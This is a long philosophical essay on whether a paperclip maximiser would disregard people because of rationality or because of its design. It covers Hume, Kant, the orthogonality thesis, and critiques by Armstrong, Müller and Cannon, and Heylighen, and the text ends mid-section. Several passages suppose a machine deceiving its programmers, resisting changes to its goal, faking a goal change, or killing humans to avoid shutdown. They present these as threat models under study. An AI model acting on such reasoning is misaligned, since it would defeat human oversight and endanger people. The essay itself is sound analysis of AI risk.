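# Would a powerful AI with a simple goal disregard human welfare because it is rational, or because of how it was built?

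## The question and the terms it needs

The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from 2003, is an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It wipes out humanity because it can use the earth's matter to make them. Writers on the risks of AI have used the example to argue that a machine far more capable than its makers might disregard them, and critics have answered that nothing truly intelligent would behave so foolishly. The two sides disagree partly about machines and partly about what "rational" means.

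The paperclip example first appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), which uses it twice. It first appears in a list of ways a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) would differ from earlier inventions. One difference is that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The example returns several pages later, in a discussion of what might go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine, whose top goal is to make paperclips,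 turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

This argument is more modest than the example's later fame might suggest. Bostrom wrote that the machine's original motivations would be up to its designers. He presented the willing servant and the paperclip maker as two possible minds, and the disaster starts with a programming error. He did not argue that a clever machine would reason its way to paperclips, and he did not estimate the probability of the accident.

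In 2003, Bostrom argued that a top goal, once in place, would tend to stay there. An agent that wants X above all has no reason to turn itself into something that wants Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. The argument need not apply to humans, who have competing drives, plans and ideals that shift with their state, and who may have no top goal at all. It applies to a machine with an explicit goal structure and one identifiable top goal. Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence that way because a friendly top goal would then be stable too. The single fixed goal that makes the paperclip maker so hard to correct was therefore partly a proposal for good design.

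Who first thought of the paperclip example is unsettled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, mentioned paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)*, a reference page on the forum Yudkowsky founded, credits him with the idea and reports that he intended a different lesson. The example is commonly read as a case where people give the machine the wrong goal and it pursues that goal. In Yudkowsky's version, people try to give it some other goal, but its internal processes settle on a target that seems arbitrary to humans, such as a molecular squiggle shaped like a paperclip. Choosing a better goal would prevent the first accident but might not prevent the second, although in both cases the machine's goal comes from how it was built.

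### Optimisers, maximisers and what they want

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions or designs for those that score high on some measure, called its *objective*. A route planner that compares thousands of routes and returns a fast one is an optimiser whose objective is travel time. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, gives a way to quantify an optimiser's strength: rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, then count how many rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If four routes out of 4,000 are at least as fast as the one the planner returned (counting that one), its choice is in the top thousandth.

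A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on its objective, however small the gain. A paperclip maximiser would choose a plan that yields a million and one paperclips over a plan that yields a million, whatever else the larger plan destroys. A route planner that stops searching once it finds a fast enough route optimises but is not a maximiser. The paperclip maximiser also has a *simple objective*, which is one that people can state briefly and that counts a single kind of thing.

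A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it wants only because it helps with a final goal. The paperclip maker's final goal is to make paperclips, and getting steel is an instrumental goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone has a drive to fill out, but which people complete to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Here, saying that a system "wants" something means only that the goal steers what the system does, whether or not it has feelings.

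A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $p$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $u$ is the outcome's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone planning a long walk who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 6 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Bringing it has a utility of 6 whether or not it rains, so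 the walker leaves it at home. With a 50% chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 5, so the walker brings it.

For the paperclip maker, $u$ is just the number of paperclips. It would choose a 1% chance of 200 million paperclips over a million for certain, because the gamble averages two million. Two outcomes with equal numbers of paperclips have equal utility, even if everyone is alive in one and dead in the other.

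*Indifference* means giving human welfare no weight, for or against, in one's final goals. An indifferent machine would not give up one paperclip to save or destroy a city. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted Yudkowsky on his blog as saying that a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms that it can use". An indifferent machine could still take good care of people as a means to its goals. For example, it would keep its engineers fed while it still needed them.

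### Two meanings of "rational"

*Instrumental rationality* is skill in choosing means to given ends, whatever those ends are. In Way's example from *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. Bostrom used "intelligence" in 2012 to mean roughly the same thing, namely skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

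But people also use "rational" for responsiveness to good reasons, including reasons about which ends to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example of someone who could be rational in the first sense but may not be in the second. A madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together perfectly. He ought to press it if reasons depend on what an agent most wants, but presumably not if they depend on what is independently worth achieving.

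Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a widely discussed view on which the instrumental principle requires agents to keep their ends and means in line, but lets them do so either by taking the means or by giving up the end. On that view, the madman who presses the button is coherent, but so is the madman who drops the whole project, so the principle does not justify the war. Similarly, decision theory (the formal study of choice under uncertainty) usually starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as "a minimal account of rationality" that sets aside which values are appropriate.

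Bostrom deliberately kept to the narrow meaning. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man might still plan flawlessly, and flawless planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. A machine's goals could fail every standard for good ends, and the machine could still have great influence on the world.

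Much of the argument about paperclips confuses the two meanings of "rational." People who call the machine rational are talking about its planning, while those who say it is plainly irrational to turn the earth into paperclips are talking about its goal, so the two sides may not disagree yet. The thought experiment stipulates that the machine plans well, but not that it has good reason to want paperclips. Whether any reasons could count against wanting them is a philosophical question.

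### Four claims

Whether an AI with a simple goal would disregard people "because it is rational" depends on which of these claims is in play:

1. Reason permits a trivial final goal. An agent could have paperclips as its only end without any failure of reasoning.
2. Reason requires an agent to maximise something. An agent that settles for enough, or that has no consistent ranking of outcomes, is to that extent irrational.
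3. A powerful maximiser that is indifferent to people would harm them.
4. The systems people build will be such maximisers.

Each explanation needs its own kind of support. Whether reason permits a trivial goal is an old question about the scope of reason. It is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The two are not quite the same, because his thesis concerns intelligence in the narrow sense, and someone could accept it and still think that a fully rational agent would have better ends.

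The claim that rationality requires maximising is much stronger than the claim that it requires agents to take the means to their ends. Way's smoker who stops buying cigarettes meets the weaker requirement without maximising anything. Defenders of the stronger claim rely largely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility is open to sure losses. Even if that conclusion holds, it does not specify what the agent should maximise.

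The claim about harm takes the goal as given and concerns what follows from it. It depends on facts about the world as well as logic. First, the machine must be powerful enough. Bostrom assumed that the first superintelligence might be able to thwart any attempt to stop it, and a paperclip maximiser without that kind of power would be a nuisance at worst. Second, people must have, or be made of, something the machine can use, or they must stand in its way.

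What kinds of AI people will build is a question about engineering, which no theory of rationality can settle. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to build. Elsewhere in the same paper, he wrote that it would be simpler to create an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about methods of construction, and it could be true of some methods and false of others.

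In an exchange he published in 2016, Caplan accepted part of the case and rejected the rest. Yudkowsky had asked which of four statements he denied: (1) intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice; (2) a paperclip maximiser would have reason to take resources and deceive its programmers; (3) AIs might gain in capability very fast or by very large margins; and (4) all this together makes unfriendly AI a critical problem. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, wrote "Agree" under the second statement, and rejected the last two. He objected that no creature is automatically nice, and that the argument needed a premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose.

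Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether this was because Caplan thought a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it was smarter than people, unlikely to become much smarter, or unlikely to exist unless a government wanted one. Someone could give the last answer, which denies that people will build such machines by accident, without taking back anything Caplan had accepted. Yudkowsky's list doesn't include the claim that reason requires maximising, and the machine in his example is a maximiser from the start.

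"A consequence of rationality" and "an artefact of design" can both be correct, because they can explain different parts of the machine's behaviour. When a chess program gives up its queen to force checkmate, good play explains the sacrifice, and the programmers' decision to score games by checkmate explains why that counts as good play. Similarly, the paperclip maker's goal might be an artefact of design, and its seizure of the steelworks a consequence of reasoning well about that goal. If reason does require maximising, designers could choose what a highly rational machine maximises, but they could stop it from maximising anything only by making it less rational. If reason rules out trivial ends, a machine that keeps pursuing paperclips has defective reason, however well it plans, and the designers' mistake was to build it that way. If reason permits trivial ends and doesn't require maximising,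 both the machine's goal and the way it pursues that goal come from how people built it.

### Strong agents with one end, weak agents with many

A further question is how a powerful agent with a single end would deal with weaker agents that have many. The paperclip maker would trade anything for enough paperclips. People have many ends, often very specific ones, such as food, sleep, their own children, a particular valley, or a promise to someone who has died. Many of these have no substitute. If people bargained away half the world's iron, most of their lives might remain intact, but losing the topsoil would kill them.

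Let $R$ be the number of paperclips the machine could make from what people hold, $C$ the number it would lose by taking those things by force, and $T$ the number it would gain from a deal that left people in place. An indifferent maximiser facing a single choice takes by force if $R - C$ is positive and larger than $T$, trades if $T$ is positive and larger than $R - C$, and leaves people alone if both are negative. Human welfare affects this choice only through people's ability to resist or to produce something useful. The dispute is over how large these quantities are and whether the machine's concern for people would be exactly zero, because even a slight concern could change the choice when $R - C$ is tiny. The quantities can also change over time, since a machine that depends on human engineers this year may not need them in ten years.

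Commenters on Caplan's post were already arguing about this. One thought that a paperclip maker would be part of a society of AIs and would cooperate rather than risk being switched off. Another granted that AIs might police one another, but asked what human police force protects squirrels, cockroaches or bacteria. A third replied that people, unlike squirrels, can talk to other rational beings, and that a better comparison was with dogs, cats and horses, which the law does protect.

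## 1739 to 2026: whether reason rules out a trivial goal

The claim that reason permits a trivial final goal is much older than AI. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued against the common view that people are virtuous when they follow reason rather than their passions. He held that we use reason only to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to learn from experience what causes what. Neither use of reason moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and if he cared about neither, the total would not matter to him. Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason alone cannot produce one. He concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

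Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot be false in the way a belief can, because it does not represent the world, any more than being thirsty or being over five feet tall does. A passion can therefore go against reason only in a loose sense, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not work. In both cases the mistake is in the judgement. Where there is no such mistake, Hume wrote, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

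A paperclip maker with accurate beliefs about steel would pass Hume's test of reasonableness. Hume's explanation for why people find this hard to accept is that they mistake calm instincts for conclusions of reason. These instincts, "originally implanted in our natures", include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. On this account, someone who feels that reason forbids turning the earth into paperclips is really feeling benevolence, which a machine would have only if something had put it there.

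Immanuel Kant took the opposite view. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise it as the claim that more rational or intelligent beings will see more clearly what is moral and be better motivated to do it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasted commands that depend on what an agent wants, such as "if you want paperclips, get steel", with a command that binds every rational agent whatever it wants. That command is to act only on rules that one could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise breaks this command, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises. A paperclip maker that lied to its engineers would break it too. A follower of Hume can reply that the liar need not have reasoned badly, because he may know both that promises would collapse if everyone lied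 and that not everyone will.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, which is a hard case for Hume. The man minds pain as much as anyone once a Tuesday comes, yet he would book an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and he chooses effective means, so Hume could not call his preference irrational. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, gives the usual diagnosis that the preference is irrational because it arbitrarily treats like cases differently.

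Sharon Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* disputes that diagnosis and defends the man as one of a class of "ideally coherent eccentrics" whose odd values fit together. Even if Parfit was right, it is unclear how far his argument extends to the paperclip maker. The Tuesday man's preference clashes with his own concern about pain, whereas the paperclip maker has no other concern for its goal to clash with. To show that it is irrational, one would have to show that caring about paperclips and not about people is arbitrary in itself, which is a much bigger claim.

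### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's argument for it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis avoids this dispute because it concerns only skill at choosing means to a goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, so he wrote that "more or less" any intelligence could go with "more or less" any goal. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

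Hume's theory would support the thesis, because if beliefs never motivate by themselves, learning more would not give a machine new final goals. But Bostrom offered three ways the thesis could survive if Hume was wrong. A machine might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might pursue a goal without having anything like human beliefs and desires. The first possibility assumes a final goal that is both overwhelming and stable, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom supposed only that programmers *could* give a machine such a goal.

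Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong (2012) defended it at much greater length in *General purpose intelligence*, but began by conceding that it is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be an idiot", and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five years to check. He claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He did not claim that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

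Armstrong started with agents that need only be possible in theory. His example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which he thought would work with any objective written into it. A commenter pointed out that AIXI can maximise only functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would need major rewriting to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Armstrong accepted the correction, which weakens his example more than his argument, because the thesis requires only that some suitable design exists.

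Unlimited computing power does not exist, so he then imagined an agent with such power and some goal G designing the best machine for pursuing G that could run in the real world. Anyone who denies that a capable machine with goal G can exist must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail to build one, even if it badly wanted to and had a million years. Because a society is itself a kind of agent, they must also say that a rich society devoted to G could not achieve it. For paperclips, this last claim is absurd, because a society that wanted them above all else would make a great many.

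Armstrong then turned to machines of roughly human ability. Some designs keep the objective in a separate part, so a programmer could swap it for another. For other designs, he appealed to the variety of human motives. A machine modelled on a person could have any goal that person had. He suggested modelling one on a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, then replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips", though he admitted that this was more speculative. Another method copies the relation between employer and employee. People will do almost anything for pay, so a machine could contain one part that works for a reward and another that gives the reward only in return for paperclips.

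Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable for superhuman machines, because people would have to reach them by some process, such as machines redesigning themselves, and that process might favour certain goals. He distinguished the claim that some goals are unreachable from a stronger claim he called convergence, that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to happen even when designers tried to prevent it. If people with immoral goals expected their machine to discover morality, they would build it not to care about morality. Armstrong also asked why machines that ended up with goals their designers didn't intend should all have the same few, when accidents and faulty code might produce widely different ones. He granted that this reasoning is weaker against the claim that a few goals are unreachable.

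Armstrong added an argument about oracles, superintelligent systems that only answer questions accurately. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level machine with goal G. The machine would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best served G, so the pair would be a superintelligence with goal G. To rule this out, a critic would have to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that its ability to predict would somehow vanish when used for the wrong goal. Armstrong's arguments don't prove the thesis, but they show how much a person has to believe to deny it.

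### Possible, or just as easy

Armstrong's case mostly supports a weak form of the thesis, that an agent with a trivial goal is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI safe, distinguishes this from a strong form. Under the strong form, getting such an agent to work is no harder than getting any equally capable agent to work, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. An agent could not achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but making paperclips is easy.

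In Arbital's main argument for the strong form, aliens offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning for this, and would do research, build factories and keep themselves fed. If people can plan well for paperclips as a means to wealth, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could apparently plan just as well. The strong form would be false if, for example, the agent needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless, and the blind spot also made it worse at science.

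Some arguments for the thesis seem to prove too much. The space of possible minds is vast, so it presumably contains some that want only paperclips. But by the same reasoning it contains minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody expects those to be good at engineering. Arbital answers that a mind that gets its sums wrong will make bad predictions, so it has reason to correct itself when the evidence comes in. A mind that wants paperclips can predict as well as any other, and it can't learn from observation that it should want something else. This answer works only if wanting paperclips is not itself a kind of error, which Hume and Kant disagree about. But even if it is an error, it need not make the mind's predictions worse.

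Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the strong form in the comments on the entry. Some readers had given the thesis a probability of 99%. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano replied that 99% was far too confident even if 50% efficiency were enough, although he would then call the thesis very likely. He thought it might fail if, for example, systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence have a basic advantage. He also thought such a failure would be more likely to put human values at a disadvantage than paperclip maximising, so it could be very bad news.

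### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Many people resist the orthogonality thesis because they are moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They argue that a superintelligent machine would discover moral facts as it would discover facts of physics, and would then act on them. This requires the machine both to learn that killing people is wrong and to be moved by what it has learned. People sometimes know what is right without being moved by it, as when someone breaks a promise he knows he should keep.

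Bostrom was willing to suppose that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully comprehends them is moved by them. He argued that a machine might still be a superb planner while lacking whatever faculty full comprehension requires. "Full comprehension" now seems to mean comprehension that moves the agent, which a realist may suspect is a trick, but the realist has the same problem. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximiser could predict with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think about right and wrong. If it still doesn't "truly understand" morality, this need not make it any worse at anything it does.

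The thesis contradicts only the kind of moral realism on which every mind that knows what is right must be motivated to do it. Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism" and distinguishes it from a more common view, that a person who calls something right is claiming, among other things, to be motivated by it. The common view concerns people who make moral judgements, and a paperclip maker need not make any. It estimates how many paperclips each plan would produce, which is a question of fact. When it kills someone for their atoms, it hasn't considered the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with them about it. Its behaviour therefore wouldn't show that morality is an illusion. A realist can hold that there are facts which make the machine's acts wrong and that it will continue anyway.

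A commenter on Armstrong's paper suggested a more interesting way for moral facts to matter. A machine might need philosophical ability, meaning skill at confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to improve itself past a certain point, and any mind with this ability might reliably arrive at the same goal. Armstrong asked why the suggestion would sound any less strange if it were about mathematical ability. The commenter answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. People make the same complaint about the Tuesday man, but the commenter applies it to goals in general.

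Another commenter objected that an agent that knows its goal is G does nothing to advance G by dropping it for being arbitrary. That seems right for an agent with a clear, fixed goal. The defender of philosophical ability replied that humans have no such goals, only tendencies and vague values expressed in ordinary language, and that evolution might nearly always produce minds like ours. Such minds might work out what to want partly through philosophy. The force of the objection therefore depends on whether people build future machines with definite goals or half-formed ones. Armstrong claimed only that convergence is very unlikely, but the defender thought even that was too strong.

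### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon criticize how writers on AI risk use the thesis. They reconstruct the argument that AI could cause human extinction from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first, it means general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it, and in the second, it means skill at reaching a given goal.

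Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of intelligence throughout. With general intelligence, they argue, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because humans can reflect on and revise their goals, and a greater intellect should be able to do so too. With purely instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why the machine would be so dangerous. A chess program deals only with the game. To conclude that it should seize the world's electricity supply to play better chess, it would have to consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also consider whether chess was worth it.

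Müller and Cannon think that writers on AI risk draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts a powerful AI can and cannot have. To illustrate this, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they assume it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a human hurts and should therefore be avoided.

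There is a principle behind the line, though. The dangerous thoughts are all about how to raise the chance of winning, and a machine can search the whole world for ways to do that without changing its goal. It can also know that stabbing hurts and that people will call it wrong. It lacks only something that would make those facts a reason to stop. People do revise their goals, but Müller and Cannon observe that they often do so when one goal conflicts with another. A machine with a single goal has no other goal to conflict with it. If it considered whether to keep trying to win at Go, it could judge only by how many games each choice would win.

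Müller and Cannon consider a reply of this kind under the heading "moral insight without moral motivation". They answer that it needs its own defence, and that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This is a fair criticism of how people state the argument. But the argument can be stated without the word "intelligence", as a claim about a machine that is capable enough to escape control and indifferent to human welfare. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage, though they would not call it superintelligence.

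### Agents that gain by changing their goals

An agent can sometimes serve its goal best by giving the goal up. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collect cases of this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, rewarding her would only waste paperclips. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the machine badly. If she could see the machine rewrite its goals so that it hated breaking its word, she would trust it, and it might end up with more paperclips.

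An agent can also gain by changing what it wants in cases that don't involve honesty. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one of them has visibly made itself loathe any share below $80, the other will probably let it have $80. In another case, a paperclip maker expects to meet enemies, so it openly changes itself to hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal because that goal counted paperclips of every colour.

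In each case the machine changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, not because it learns that paperclips are worthless. The change helps only if other agents can at least partly see it and if how they treat the machine matters to its old goal. Faking the change would serve that goal even better. Miller and colleagues write that the orthogonality thesis applies in full when a machine is by far the most powerful agent around.

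The thesis is hardest to defend when many evenly matched machines are competing to survive. Suppose a machine gains more resources as it devotes a larger share of its goals to influencing other agents, and machines that fall slightly behind die. Competition then pushes that share towards 100% unless the machines can agree on a limit. A machine that originally aimed to make paperclips might survive with almost none of that goal left.

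These cases count only against a strong version of the thesis, that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any intelligence in *every* environment. Miller and colleagues say so, and they do not dispute the weaker version, that each combination is possible in *some* environment. Arbital's strong form makes a different claim, about the extra difficulty that a particular goal creates. It survives these cases fairly well, because a machine devoted to human happiness would face the same pressure to rewrite itself.

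### Selection and evolution

Two arguments from 2026 take competition and evolution further. One comes from followers of the British philosopher Nick Land, who grant that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that superintelligence need not be kind, but expect competition to eliminate machines with trivial goals. They argue that a paperclip maker has to keep redefining "paperclip" as its theories of physics change, while a rival that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't have this problem. Over time, they argue, the drives that help with any goal become final goals, and the strongest of these is the drive for more intelligence.

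Arbital answers part of this by arguing that a paperclip maker doesn't have to love science to do science. It only has to see that research now means more paperclips later, and if a critic can spot a better long-run strategy, so can the machine. Keeping the goal itself intact would still take resources, but the amount might be tiny. Selection also needs rivals, so a machine that defeated all of them early could keep its goal. Land's followers answer that staying dominant would demand endless further thought, but a machine could do that thinking for the sake of paperclips. The selection argument may still be right about which machines would last in a long, close contest. It would not reassure anyone about human welfare, because a machine that wants only more intelligence could be just as indifferent to people.

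Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values cannot be independent of each other in any realistic agent. In living things, he argues, values filter for relevance. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without working out what would happen if it swallowed. An agent without such filters would have to examine every possible course of action. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a game of chess has roughly $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and endless other things. Heylighen concludes that a machine that pursued only one measure would either be overwhelmed by possibilities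 or stay confined to a small niche.

Heylighen's chess example also counts against his argument. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining $10^{88}$ sequences because they have methods for picking out promising positions. This relevance filter serves only the goal of winning at chess. Heylighen does show that no real machine could find the best of all possible plans, so a perfect maximiser could not exist. But a machine could use rough shortcuts that track paperclips and none that track human welfare.

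Heylighen could reply that shortcuts for chess work only for chess, and that a machine able to cope with the whole world would have to learn its filters from something much broader. Language models learn theirs from human writing, and he argues that they absorb human values in the process. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it, because that is how people write. He thinks there is zero probability that a model asked for a design to maximise paperclip production would suggest using human flesh. He gives no measurement for that figure, and later training could change what a model absorbed from text. Even if he is right about language models, their values would come from the material people trained them on, and a different way of building machines could leave those values out. His claim that a single-minded machine would be less intelligent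 is an objection to the strong form of the thesis, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

### From possible to likely

If the weak form of the thesis is true, we can't conclude that a machine will care about people just because it is intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in roughly this way. Training a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, whether human welfare or the objective moral good. According to Arbital, because intelligence does not determine an AI's goals, people could build an AI that is nice to them, but if they tried and failed, its intelligence would not correct the mistake.

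None of this makes a trivial goal likely. Perhaps most of the goals a machine could have leave people out, but engineers do not pick goals at random. The probability of an indifferent machine depends on who is building it, what they want and how reliably their methods produce it. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that people might predict a machine's goals from its designers' intentions, if the designers were competent enough to carry them out, or from a particular person's motives, if the machine were a copy of that person's brain.

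Armstrong treated the thesis partly as a statement of ignorance. As far as anyone knew in 2012, people who could build a superintelligence could give it more or less any goal, and he expected this range to narrow as they learned how AI would work in practice. Just before the first such machines were built, he wrote, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed". An AI with any goal would still be possible in theory, but the likely outcomes would be the goals its designers wanted or a few specific errors.

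## 2001 to 2011: how a maximiser differs from a human-like agent

Many people who accept that a machine could have any goal still find it hard to imagine a machine that is indifferent to human welfare. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, attributed this to the built-in assumptions people use to predict what others want and how they will react. Every intelligent being our ancestors met was human, so these assumptions only had to be right about humans, and nothing warns us when we apply them to something else.

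His main example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might work out that the attacker wanted to damage it, and politely ask him to stop wanting that. It would consider hitting back only after understanding that someone can be hostile to it, that the two of them are now opponents, as in chess, and that people punch less often when they expect to be punched back. Even then, retaliation would be an instrumental goal, and with a crowd watching it would probably not be worth the trouble.

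People often told Yudkowsky that the machine would give itself a reflex to retaliate because a reflex is faster. He answered that speed matters much more to brains, whose cells fire about 200 times a second, than to processors that take two billion steps a second. A reflex might make the machine's response 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%, but the machine would then also retaliate when doing so harmed its goals. He thought other human motives were likewise complicated products of evolution that do not appear in a program unless something puts them there. He had hand-written programs in mind. Training on human text, which came later, might put such motives there.

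### One end or many

A paperclip maximiser has one final goal, while a human-like agent has many. It is odd that humans have many, because they evolved by natural selection, which favours only inclusive genetic fitness. This is success at passing on copies of one's genes, whether through offspring or other relatives. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection did not produce people who want only inclusive genetic fitness. Such people would eat only because food helps them reproduce, and they would not have sex with contraception. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a drain on the family.

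A maximiser is possible in principle. An animal with no separate drive to eat would still eat if it wanted offspring and knew that it would otherwise starve, which answers the objection that such an animal would die of hunger. But maximising fitness takes a lot of knowledge. Biologists worked out much of what affects fitness only in the last century, so an early human who tried to maximise it would have failed badly.

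The order of events mattered too. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. By then, selection had given them rewards for things that usually went with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, alliances and helping siblings. An animal ate fruit in autumn because it tasted good, without needing to foresee that this would store fat for the winter and let it mate in spring. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. That took a much smaller change to the brain than replacing all the rewards with a single goal.

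Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001 with an imaginary adding machine that reproduces best when its sums come to 67. Over many generations, its descendants acquire a reflex to add 4 to 63, another to add 5 to 62, and so on. They add 8 to 61 because no mutation has yet supplied the right reflex. A general rule for subtraction would handle every number, but selection builds up one reflex at a time and can't plan ahead. He borrowed a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers".

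One participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that ideas and customs copy themselves and compete as genes do, but much faster, and that they determine more of the human mind than genes do. If so, people have goals beyond those their genes gave them.

This history makes it less likely that selecting for paperclip production would create a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine might instead have a dozen other goals that happened to go with making paperclips while it was learning, but human welfare need not be one of them. And a programmer, unlike natural selection, can sometimes write a single goal directly into a machine.

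### Ends that can be satisfied

An animal that never felt full would have no time left to sleep, mate or watch for predators, which is probably why natural selection favoured appetites that fade after a meal. The paperclip maker's drive to make paperclips never fades, and this difference affects how an agent divides its resources.

Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between two ends, spending $x$ on one and $y$ on the other. Its utility function is linear:

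$$u = 0.999x + 0.001y$$

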